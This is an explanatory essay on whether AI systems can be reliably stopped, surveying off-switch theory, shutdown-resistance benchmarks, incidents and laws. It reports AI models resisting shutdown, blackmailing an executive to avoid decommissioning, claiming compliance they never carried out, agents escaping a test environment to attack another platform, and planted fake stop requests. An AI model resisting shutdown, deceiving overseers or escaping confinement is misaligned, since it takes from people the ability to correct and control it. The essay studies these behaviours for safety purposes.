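The robot does best by deferring to the person, who allows good actions and blocks bad ones. If the person presses the switch, the robot learns that the action would have done harm. It therefore has no reason to disable the switch or to switch itself off.

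Suppose the person makes the wrong choice at the same rate, e, whether the action is good or bad. The value of deferring becomes 6 × (1 − e) − 8 × e = 6 − 14e. Deferring is still better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43.

The more confident a robot is that an action is good, the fewer human mistakes it takes to make deferring worse than acting at once. Suppose the robot estimates a 0.9 probability that the action is good, with a value of 10, and a 0.1 probability that it is bad, with a value of −20. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7. If the person misjudges the action with probability e, deferring is worth 9 × (1 − e) − 2 × e = 9 − 11e, which falls below 7 once e exceeds about 0.18. Above that error rate, the robot serves the person better, by its own estimate, if it bypasses them.

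| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate above which deferring is not the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

The last row corresponds to a general result in the paper. A robot that is certain what the person wants has a reason to defer only if the person never makes a mistake. If the person is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the other options, and it is better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

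The probabilities in the table are the robot's own estimates, which may be wrong. A robot that is 99% confident because of a programming error will bypass a fairly reliable person in the cases where it needs correction. The game's argument for off switches therefore holds only for robots whose confidence matches how often they are right.

Sometimes it is reasonable for an AI system not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's estimate of what it should do is fairly accurate, and the toddler would not know when to stop it, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch. A parent with a remote control would be a better judge of when to stop the car.

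### How people's mistakes affect deference

A fixed error rate makes the arithmetic easy, but people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues represent this with a formula for the probability that a person allows an action worth U:

probability of allowing it = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The higher β is, the more random the person's choices are. With β = 5, the person wrongly blocks the action worth +10 about 12% of the time, but wrongly allows the action worth −20 only about 2% of the time. For the robot that is 90% confident, deferring is then worth about 7.9, compared with 7 for acting at once.

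When the robot's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value increases. C is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's choices depend on whether the action is good. The second term is what it would expect to lose if the switch went off at random, for example because of lightning. The robot does better by deferring when it is very uncertain about the action's value and the person's choices are informative.

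Designers cannot simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at proposing useful actions. In the paper's simulations, uncertainty beyond what the evidence justified made the robot more willing to defer but less valuable to its users. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, so the problem may be worse for agents with many tools.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reformulates the game and likewise finds that a robot has less reason to accept the switch if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, object that it is unrealistic for the irrational person always to pick the worse option. They repeat the analysis with people who try to choose well but make errors. They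 find that deferring is never the best choice for a robot that is certain of such a person's wishes, and that for an uncertain robot it depends on the case.

Benavoli and colleagues also point out that training could make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask people which of two AI answers is better without letting them say that they cannot compare the two, for example because one is kinder and the other more accurate. People forced to choose may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. A robot that learns from these choices could treat the inconsistency as a sign of poor judgement, which would give it less reason to defer. Letting people say that they cannot compare two answers would remove this source of error.

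The game's most important assumption is that the robot aims only to benefit the person. A robot built to maximise deliveries would learn nothing relevant from the switch, because the person's disapproval has no bearing on the number of deliveries. The game is also limited because the switch is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that could learn this in another way might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

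Obedience also has a drawback, because people make mistakes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who found that a robot with a good model of a person's preferences can serve that person better by acting on those preferences than by following every instruction. But a robot can act on a poor model as if it were a good one, and that is when people most need to be able to switch it off.

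### Learning systems that ignore interruptions

The robot in the off-switch game reasons about the switch, but a system can also learn to avoid interruptions through trial and error. *New paper: "Safely interruptible agents"* (2016), a note from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, explains that a learning agent might eventually disable its red button if interruptions reduce its rewards.

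In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) looked for learning methods that do not teach an agent to prevent or seek interruptions. Roughly, a learner is safely interruptible if it eventually behaves the same way whether or not people interrupted it during training.

Two common methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, show the difference. In both, the agent estimates how much reward will follow each action. After acting, it adjusts its estimate towards the reward it just received plus the estimated value of the next step. Q-learning bases that value on the best action available at the next step, while Sarsa bases it on the action the agent actually takes.

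A hypothetical delivery robot earns a reward of 10 for reaching a customer through a corridor, or 7 for taking a longer route. Half the time it enters the corridor, a supervisor halts it and it earns nothing. Q-learning values entering the corridor at 10, because delivering the parcel is the best thing the robot could do next. Sarsa counts the enforced halts as the robot's own actions, so it values entering the corridor at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The Sarsa robot therefore learns to take the longer route and avoid the supervisor, while the Q-learning robot keeps using the corridor.

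Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. In the example, the modified Sarsa would use the action the robot would have chosen without the supervisor. They also show that an idealised learner, too powerful for any real computer to run, could be safely interruptible in a very wide range of environments. These results require limits on how often the interruptions happen.

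A drawback of this approach is that the Q-learning robot learns nothing from being halted, so a supervisor with a good reason to keep it out of the corridor will have to go on halting it. The robot in the off-switch game does not have this problem, because it treats a press of the switch as evidence that its plan was bad. Designers may want a system to learn from interruptions what people object to without also learning to avoid those people.

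The proofs also concern what agents learn from being interrupted. A language model trained on text about off switches could infer, without ever having been interrupted, that shutdown would end its task. Preventing an agent from learning to resist through experience would not help if it can arrive at resistance by planning.

### Why useful agents may interfere with a shutdown button

Thornley studied agents that plan ahead, without assuming that they aim to benefit anyone. In his basic set-up, an agent knows that somebody may press its shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. These choices affect only the probability of a press.

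Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and the shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone. Its expected value is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. If it can reduce that chance to 10%, its expected value rises to 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so it will try to prevent the press. If the values were reversed, it would try to get the button pressed. This illustrates the first of Thornley's three theorems, that under certain conditions an agent that prefers one outcome will act to make it more likely.

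Designers might try to make the agent value both outcomes equally, but a small change in one outcome can make the agent prefer it to the other. An agent that is indifferent between shutting down and completing ten deliveries will prefer completing eleven deliveries to shutting down. The second theorem suggests that this problem is common. An agent has to distinguish finely between better and worse results to be useful, so it will often prefer either that somebody presses the button or that nobody does.

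According to the third theorem, patient agents will give up something now to influence whether the button is pressed later, and the more patient they are, the more they will give up. For example, suppose an agent gains 1 unit for each day it runs, starting tomorrow, and can reduce the probability of a permanent shutdown tonight from 50% to 10%. The table shows the most it would give up to do so, depending on how much it values each day compared with the day before.

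| Value of each day relative to the previous day | Total value of running indefinitely | Most the agent would pay today |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.4 |
| 90% | 9 | 3.6 |
| 99% | 99 | 39.6 |

Patience is useful in an agent, since an impatient one might skip a safety check or start a long trip without charging its battery. But patience also makes the agent willing to give up more present work to protect its future. Designers therefore face a trade-off between patience and the ability to shut the agent down.

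Thornley presents the theorems as a guide for designers, not as proof that interruptible agents are impossible. An agent that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one of the theorems' conditions. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Designers could try to train an agent to dislike tampering, but Thornley thinks this would be difficult.

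Thorstad replies that a request to shut down changes the situation. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent might generally prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks. The request is evidence that continuing could be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

Like the off-switch game, this reply assumes that the agent cares about people's wishes or learns from their warnings. It also doesn't address what the agent does before anyone makes a request. An agent that would obey a shutdown request could still hide the problem that would prompt one, just as a dog that expects to hear "drop it" may swallow faster.

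### What a neutral agent gives up

Thornley and others have tried to remove the motive to resist shutdown by building agents with no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained such agents in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to postpone its shutdown. They rewarded the agent for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time it had, and for choosing short and long runs equally often. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

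Agents that are neutral about when they are shut down pass up worthwhile work. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run or two in a long one. An ordinary agent always postpones its shutdown and collects two, while a neutral agent chooses the long run only half the time and averages 1.5. If the long run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still choose it half the time and average 50.5.

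In this example, nobody has asked the agent to shut down early, so losing the coins does not improve safety on that occasion. Thorstad argues that designers should find out how likely resistance is before accepting such losses. Cullen and colleagues recognise the problem themselves. The losses may be reasonable for an agent that controls dangerous equipment but excessive for one that sorts holiday photographs.

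### Ranking the stop command above every other aim

Benavoli and colleagues instead propose giving obedience to a stop command absolute priority. They first show that a large bonus for obeying is not enough, because a long enough list of tasks can outweigh any bonus. If obeying is worth 100 and each remaining task is worth 10, an agent with three tasks left will stop, since carrying on would gain it only 30, but an agent with eleven tasks left will ignore the command, since carrying on would gain it 110.

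With an infinite bonus, an agent that has obeyed the command could also no longer tell which of two jobs was more useful, because infinity plus 5 is the same as infinity plus 7.

The researchers instead give each option two scores and rank options by the first, using the second only to break ties. The first score is 1 if the agent follows the person's command about shutting down and 0 if it does not. The second is the value of the agent's work. An option that scores (1, 3) beats one that scores (0, 1,000,000), and (1, 7) beats (1, 3). The agent therefore prefers more valuable work, but no amount of it justifies disobeying the command.

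The first score must depend on what the person has said. Shutting down scores 1 when the person has said "stop", and staying on scores 1 when the person wants the agent to continue. An agent that always preferred staying on would try to prevent its own shutdown, and one that always preferred shutting down would try to cause it, as in Thornley's first theorem. Benavoli and colleagues warn that an agent might learn such a fixed preference if its training data left out the command. They therefore recommend building in the priority and letting the agent learn only the value of its tasks. This is easy to specify in a formula, but their paper doesn't show how to guarantee it in a language model, which learns much of its behaviour from examples.

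In this model, the person gives the command before the agent acts, so it does not cover an agent that acts earlier to prevent one. Giving future commands the same absolute priority could make the agent too cautious. Benavoli and colleagues describe this problem for the rule "do not kill", which might stop a robot from driving at all, because every car journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. Similarly, an agent that must never miss a stop command might refuse to enter a tunnel where it could lose its signal.

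*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a proposal by Vincent Conitzer to make shutdown an agent's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. A weak agent that cannot shut itself down does the work instead. An agent capable enough to escape its controls uses that ability to shut itself down. Perez points out that this helps only if developers treat the shutdown as a warning and stop building stronger systems.

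People can also stop an agent without relying on its preferences. Perez notes that a language model only produces text, and that ordinary software turns that text into actions such as sending an email. Whatever the model writes, people can revoke the software's passwords, close its accounts or cut its connection. These controls are reassuring as long as the agent can't get around them. This is why researchers who doubt that they can build a reliably obedient agent emphasize limiting what it can reach.

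### Refusing to act and refusing to stop

Some researchers want machines to disobey in certain cases. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) compares such a machine to a guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into the path of a car. The model Mirsky uses has five steps. The machine maintains general goals, such as the handler's safety. It interprets the immediate command, infers how the person plans to carry it out and checks whether the plan conflicts with the goals. If it does, the machine tries to resolve the conflict, for example by asking a question, suggesting another plan or, if necessary, overriding the command.

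Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, add that a machine should justify its refusal, and that people should be able to overrule it in some cases. Anyone overruling it would have to show that they have the authority to do so and accept liability for the result. The table summarises their proposal.

| Reason for refusing | Example | Can the user overrule it? |
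|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | A robot cannot make a sandwich because there is no food | No |
| It would endanger the user | A surgeon orders a risky procedure | Yes |
| It would endanger others | An industrial robot could injure nearby workers | No |
| It would damage the machine | A passenger tells a robot taxi to drive off-road | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | A passenger orders an illegal U-turn on an empty street | Yes |
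| It is inefficient | Another robot is due to clean up the spill | In an emergency |

The proposal has some weak points. In another of the paper's examples, a robot refuses to send phishing emails because this would be wrong. Under the table's rules, the user could overrule it after a discussion and a promise to accept liability, which a criminal might readily give. The paper is also inconsistent about the guide robot, which it lists as a case where the user should have no choice, although the table lets users overrule refusals that protect only themselves.

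All the refusals in the table are compatible with an off switch, so a developer can build a machine that refuses harmful orders and still halts on command. If a robot refuses to send phishing emails, its owner can switch it off, and the emails still don't get sent. Refusing to act and stopping usually have the same immediate result, but a machine that refuses to stop keeps affecting the world against someone's wishes.

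Mistakes are usually easier to recover from when a machine refuses to act than when it refuses to stop. If a guide robot mistakenly detects an oncoming car and refuses to cross, its handler loses a few seconds. But if a machine wrongly keeps running after being told to stop, the harm continues until someone finds another way to stop it. Refusing to act can also cause harm, as when a robot wrongly refuses to fetch urgent medicine, but a person can often get the medicine another way.

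Some of Mirsky's examples go beyond refusing to act. A warehouse robot breaks through the fence around its permitted area to remove explosives from a fire, and a driverless car exceeds its speed limit during a passenger's medical crisis. These actions could save lives if the machine has assessed the situation correctly. But if a faulty sensor falsely indicated a fire, the robot has taken explosives out of a secure area unnecessarily. The case for letting machines refuse to act is therefore stronger than the case for letting them exceed their limits.

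The distinction is less clear when a machine has to delay a stop for safety, as a guide robot should if its handler says "stop" halfway across a busy road. A machine could use this exception to avoid ever stopping if it always judged stopping to be dangerous, so designers need to define the safe state and how long the machine may take to reach it.

### When a stop does harm

An off switch can cause harm even if the machine obeys it. Perez notes that an escalator that stops abruptly can injure its riders, and that shutting down a chemical plant too suddenly can cause the release its operators wanted to prevent. On a railway, stopping one train affects others. Benavoli and colleagues make a similar point about an aircraft's autopilot, which the crew can switch off safely because a qualified pilot is there to take over. Giving the stop command absolute priority therefore makes sense only if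 the machine's surroundings allow it to stop safely.

A working stop control may also fail to protect people if nobody notices the problem or feels responsible for stopping the machine. Perez describes an accident in February 2026, when a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. People passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

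Another risk is that the wrong person interrupts an agent. In a case Perez cites, a stranger changed his display name to match that of an AI agent's owner and told the agent to shut down. The agent complied without checking who he was, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

In the off-switch game, the robot gains by deferring because it learns from the person's choice whether the action is good, but it may learn nothing from a stranger's choice. If someone decides at random whether to press the switch, e is 0.5 and the value of deferring in the first example falls from 6 to −1, which is worse than switching off. A stop control therefore needs rules about who can use it. For a machine that could injure bystanders, it may still be best to let anyone press the button, since an unnecessary halt usually does less harm than a delay in stopping.

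### Whether an autonomous machine deserves respect

A different objection is that stopping a machine could wrong the machine itself. Hooker (2018) argues this in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* without assuming that machines have feelings. He considers a machine autonomous if people can explain its behaviour by the reasons it gives, as well as by its circuits and software. For example, a household robot might leave the dishes unwashed and explain that its mechanic has found rust in its joints.

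Hooker argues that reasons must apply to everyone. Someone who lies merely for convenience endorses the same lie by anyone in that position. But if everyone lied for convenience, nobody would believe the lies and telling them would be pointless. Hooker concludes that unethical behaviour rests on incoherent reasons and is not a genuine exercise of autonomy, so a truly autonomous machine would be ethical. By the same reasoning, people who violate another agent's autonomy endorse violations of their own, so they owe respect to autonomous machines too.

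Hooker's view has consequences for off switches. Under it, an owner may not throw away an autonomous robot to buy a newer one, or lock it in a closet against its will during a holiday if it has been behaving properly. The owner may prevent unethical behaviour, but must interfere as little as possible. If the robot wrecks the furniture between cleaning jobs, the owner may install a software fix that stops the wrecking and leaves the cleaning alone.

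Hooker also allows people to power the robot down for repairs. He compares this to surgery and argues that a fully autonomous robot would consent, because it might be unable to perform its duties without the repair. His theory is therefore compatible with temporary interruption to correct a fault, but it conflicts much more with permanent shutdown, which he compares to murder. He acknowledges that this could leave people with a growing number of obsolete machines, and he considers building machines that eventually die.

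*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* replies that humans are autonomous but still wage wars and discriminate, so autonomy does not guarantee ethical conduct. This does not quite answer Hooker, who would say that people acting unethically are not exercising autonomy. But under his definition, people cannot know whether a machine is autonomous until they know whether it will behave ethically, and a machine that has given excellent reasons for years could still do something terrible.

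Hooker accepts that some attempts to build autonomous machines will produce "clever scoundrels" and that people will need safeguards against malfunction. Since people can't reliably tell the scoundrels from the ethical machines in advance, they have a reason to keep an off switch on both. An ethical machine that understood this uncertainty might well agree to it. People would then show respect for the machine in how they use the switch, for example by saving its memory and turning it back on after a repair.

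### The case against full autonomy

Two position papers conclude that the risks of fully autonomous AI outweigh its benefits. Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users hand over more control, and that an agent free to run its own code could override human control. Mistakes can also build up over many steps, and an outsider can hijack an agent and make it reveal confidential information. Mitchell and colleagues prefer systems that leave some control with people.

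*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* opposes AI that sets its own objectives without responsible human oversight. Its authors reject lifting this restriction after a certain time because they expect some of the risks to persist. They answer the argument that human involvement slows progress by saying that removing it would leave people without a meaningful role. They don't prescribe one form of oversight for every system, so a designer can't tell from their position alone when a person must approve an action and when an off switch is enough.

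Only some of the twelve arguments support interruptibility. The danger that an AI might adopt a harmful goal or evade human control is a good reason to have a reliable way to stop it. Job losses are a reason to keep people employed, which an off switch does not do. Biased decisions call for regular checks, because an off switch is useful only after someone has noticed the bias.

Both papers accept some systems that act without orders. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* accepts autonomous AI under human oversight, and Mitchell and colleagues accept agents with limited autonomy. An assistant that notices a gas leak at night and closes the valve without asking could meet both papers' conditions, provided the residents can override it and it does not rewrite its own limits. The argument for interruptibility is also compatible with a machine starting work on its own initiative, but the more often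 it does so, the more people depend on being able to stop it.

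## Tests, incidents and laws on stopping AI systems

Whether people can stop today's AI agents depends partly on the agents and partly on who has the means and authority to intervene. In tests, most models usually stop when told to, but the rates vary greatly between tests.

### Models that keep working after a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the best-known test, which Thorstad describes. They gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would trigger their shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

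Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and nothing indicated that the shutdown was more important. When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 2% only when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

According to Perez, most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank the user's message. Perez reports that models told to allow shutdown resisted up to 97% of the time. That maximum probably comes from a test with the instruction in the system prompt.

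Thorstad objects that this was one study of one task with no harm at stake, and that only one of the 13 models still had a serious problem when given clear instructions. A Google DeepMind team later eliminated the behaviour in three models by telling them how to carry out the shutdown and, separately, by telling them that a more capable system would replace them. Models trying to survive should have resisted more after learning that they would be replaced, so those three were probably confused about what to do. Even so, a stop command that works only when the user words it carefully is a poor safeguard in an emergency.

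### Stop requests in the middle of a task

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, inserted stop requests into recordings of coding agents at work. They tested seven models on 150 recordings, with six requests at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 trials. The agents could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

With this check available, the agents failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of benchmark tasks, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. The researchers also ran the benchmark tasks without the signature system. Separately, they hid fake stop requests in files and query results that the agents read, to which the right response was to keep working. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the benchmark with the highest overall rate.

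| Model | Did not comply, with signature check | Did not comply, without it | Stopped for a fake request, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |

When requests are unsigned, agents that readily obey their operator also tend to obey impostors. Some of the apparent resistance in the middle column may therefore be reasonable caution. Fable 5 ignored almost a quarter of the genuine requests when it could not verify them and none when it could. But in the developers' sessions, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine.

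The most common reason the agents gave on Terminal-Bench was that the request seemed suspicious, although few of those agents used the check. Others put the task first or said they had nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because it had used 95% of its computing budget, it responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", treating the order to stop as a deadline. The reasons agents give may not be the actual causes of their behaviour.

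These rates measure whether an agent will stop itself when asked, not whether it could defeat an operator who cuts its connection, because on the benchmark tasks the researchers recorded the agents' proposed commands but did not run them. Biyani and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent could score perfectly while manipulating its operator into never asking it to stop.

### Benchmarks with a broader definition

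Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *SurvAIval*. They tested 15 models in 142 scenarios in which a simulated human gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, hand its work to a replacement or give up access to a system. The agents showed what the researchers call self-preservation in 26.4% of episodes. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

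That figure includes agents that argued but then complied, which is not resistance. In 70% of the self-preservation cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the human did not get the outcome they needed. In 43% of the self-preservation cases, the agent seemed to comply in conversation, but the record of its actions showed that it never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate in this benchmark, but it failed to comply in at most 1.1% of Biyani and colleagues' trials with a signature check. The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the situation. Many of Zhang and colleagues' scenarios put pressure on the agent, for example by making the shutdown permanent or leaving nobody to review its decision. When the researchers replaced deletion with a restriction, the share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the needed outcome fell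 from 24% to 12%. This seems to conflict with DeepMind's result that models complied after learning they would be replaced, but the tasks and models were different.

A third benchmark, *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026), tested 21 models in realistic workplace scenarios without open threats or harmful instructions. The scenarios were built around five possible motives for misbehaviour, one of which was resisting shutdown or restrictions. Perez argues that resistance is among the less common problems in realistic settings, citing a rate of 15.8% for this motive compared with 26.0% for cutting corners to save effort.

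Chen and colleagues counted cases in which an agent took a specified risky action, such as deceiving someone or violating their privacy, in a scenario designed around the motive. The 15.8% therefore does not appear to be the share of agents that refused to stop. The scenarios also contained facts chosen to encourage the risky action, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

### What the tests can predict

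Perez accepts that these experiments show resistance is possible but do not show that it is common. The dilemmas are simplified, the models often identify the scenario as a possible test, and nobody has measured how often agents in ordinary use resist being stopped.

The first objection is strongest for experiments that leave the model little choice. In an Anthropic experiment, models in a simulated company learned that they faced decommissioning, and leading models blackmailed the responsible executive in 79% to 96% of runs. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that harmful action was the only option that preserved the model's goal. The models may have been solving the problem they were given, without having a general tendency to preserve themselves. The review rates the evidence for self-preservation as positive but weak.

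The results could be too reassuring if models behave better when they suspect a test. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding from the same experiment that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it stated that it was a test. The runs were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

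More realistic tests reduce both problems. Biyani and colleagues had two other AI models estimate the probability that each transcript came from a test. The average was at least 0.95 for both benchmarks but 0.79 for the developers' sessions, about the same as for transcripts of genuine use (0.81). The 1.4% rate from the developers' sessions is therefore probably the best available guide to how coding agents respond to a verified request. It is weak evidence about agents that do other work or whose operators have no signature system.

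### Two stops in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when agents left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Perez cites an August investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, which found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

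Hugging Face's security team, with help from its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents.

The agents clearly acted without orders when they attacked Hugging Face. The incident is weaker evidence that they resisted interruption. They escaped their confinement, but according to Perez, the intrusion ended when Hugging Face acted against it.

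A month earlier, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models that were working as intended: Claude Fable 5, which the company had released to the public three days before, and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report cited by Perez. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after Anthropic had trained a filter against a known way of bypassing its safeguards.

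### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that a stop button is only one part of being able to stop a system, and asks what people can stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. These questions are easy to answer for an escalator, because the button stops the whole machine, anyone may press it, the danger is visible and no expertise is needed.

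Hugging Face could see the attack and defend its systems, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI ran the agents but took days to connect them to the attack. In the June case, Anthropic clearly had the technical means to withdraw its models. It disputed the evidence, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already known, and called for a transparent legal process for such decisions.

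Even the first question is difficult for an AI agent, because the agent runs in several places. Perez lists six points at which someone could intervene: the model, its connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Suppose a company wants to halt an agent that pays its bills. If the company stops the model, a payment instruction the agent has already sent may still go through. If the company shuts down the agent's server, someone can restart the program on another one.

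### Who stops harmful AI systems

Perez coded 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, and dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. In 80% of the remaining 1,213, nothing stopped the system.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A company or other private organisation withdrew it | 76 |
| A regulator or government ordered a halt | 58 |
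| A court ordered a halt | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system worked | 32 |

The 80% covers only incidents in the database, not all dangerous AI systems. A company that quietly switches off a faulty system before it hurts anyone is unlikely to appear there. The figure also depends on what counts as a stop. A mall's decision to put away its security robots within days of one hitting a child does not count, because the harm was already complete, yet Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a car killed a pedestrian does.

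Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, first each classified every incident independently, following instructions that Perez had fixed beforehand. Perez then resolved disagreements by set rules and personally decided the disputed cases that involved agents or physical harm.

In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what, if anything, had stopped the system. Because most incidents had no stop, they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which the models had agreed, and five needed correction. These cases were deliberately chosen to be hard, so the overall error rate is probably lower.

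### Missing authority and missing technology

In 340 of the 972 incidents in which nobody stopped the system, someone could have. In the other 632, a stop was possible only in principle. Perez classified the gap as legal in 506 of these, because the technology existed but nobody had clear authority to use it or require its use. In the remaining 126, nobody had yet built the technology.

Both the chance of a stop and the kind of gap varied with how autonomous the system was.

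| | Not an agent | Assists a human decision | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 883 | 210 | 120 |
| Something stopped the system | 18% | 23% | 32% |
| Where a stop was possible but absent, authority was the missing element | 87% | 58% | 14% |

The higher rate for agents remained when Perez adjusted for the type of harm. Institutions may be warier of autonomous machines, or these machines may be more dangerous, but the data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The two AI coders also agreed less often on how autonomous a system was than on what had stopped it.

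The gap also varied with the type of harm. Authority was missing in 83% to 92% of the cases involving informational, societal or economic harm, but in only 20% of those involving physical harm. Part of this contrast comes from Perez's rule of classifying the spread of deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although no reliable technology exists to screen such content in advance. Someone who gave more weight to that technical limit would find fewer legal gaps.

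The last row of the table provides little evidence about office software, because 23 of the 30 agents for which the technology was missing were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents. The data also predate the attack on Hugging Face, since they come from a May 2026 copy of the database.

Perez found only two incidents of a system resisting a stop. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In the other, the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Both could happen without the system working out how to stay on. The car, for example, may not have recognised the police stop.

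### Laws that require a way to stop

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and corporate frameworks for governing AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. These are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two South Korean acts and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. All seven had been enacted, but several were not yet in force.

The proportion depends on which of the 40 are counted. Nine are technical standards or corporate commitments, most of which have no legal force. Another 13 are similar American state laws on companion chatbots. None of these laws requires the operator to end a conversation, but Georgia, Connecticut and Washington forbid statements designed to discourage a user from taking a break. Those bans could cover some of the manipulative goodbyes that companion apps use.

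Only three of the seven provide a way to stop a running system. The others mostly let authorities suspend a service or make a company withdraw permission to use it.

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to build in a stop button or a similar procedure. The organisation using the system must assign people to oversee it, and must suspend it if it has reason to think the system presents a risk. But no public authority can order someone to press the button. The Act also does not define the "safe state" that the system must reach when it stops. For an agent halfway through a series of payments, a safe state could mean finishing them, cancelling them or freezing everything.

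South Korea has almost the opposite arrangement. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can call for an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the responsible minister can only recommend that companies adopt a shutdown function, so an agency could demand a shutdown from a company that has no way to carry it out. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to stop a violation, but only after an investigation.

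Vietnam's law comes closest to combining the two. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also require a suspension.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

No American law on AI authorizes anyone to halt a running system, though large majorities in polls want an off switch. The June order to Anthropic was an export-control measure. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying a model's development or release, but not for stopping one that is already running.

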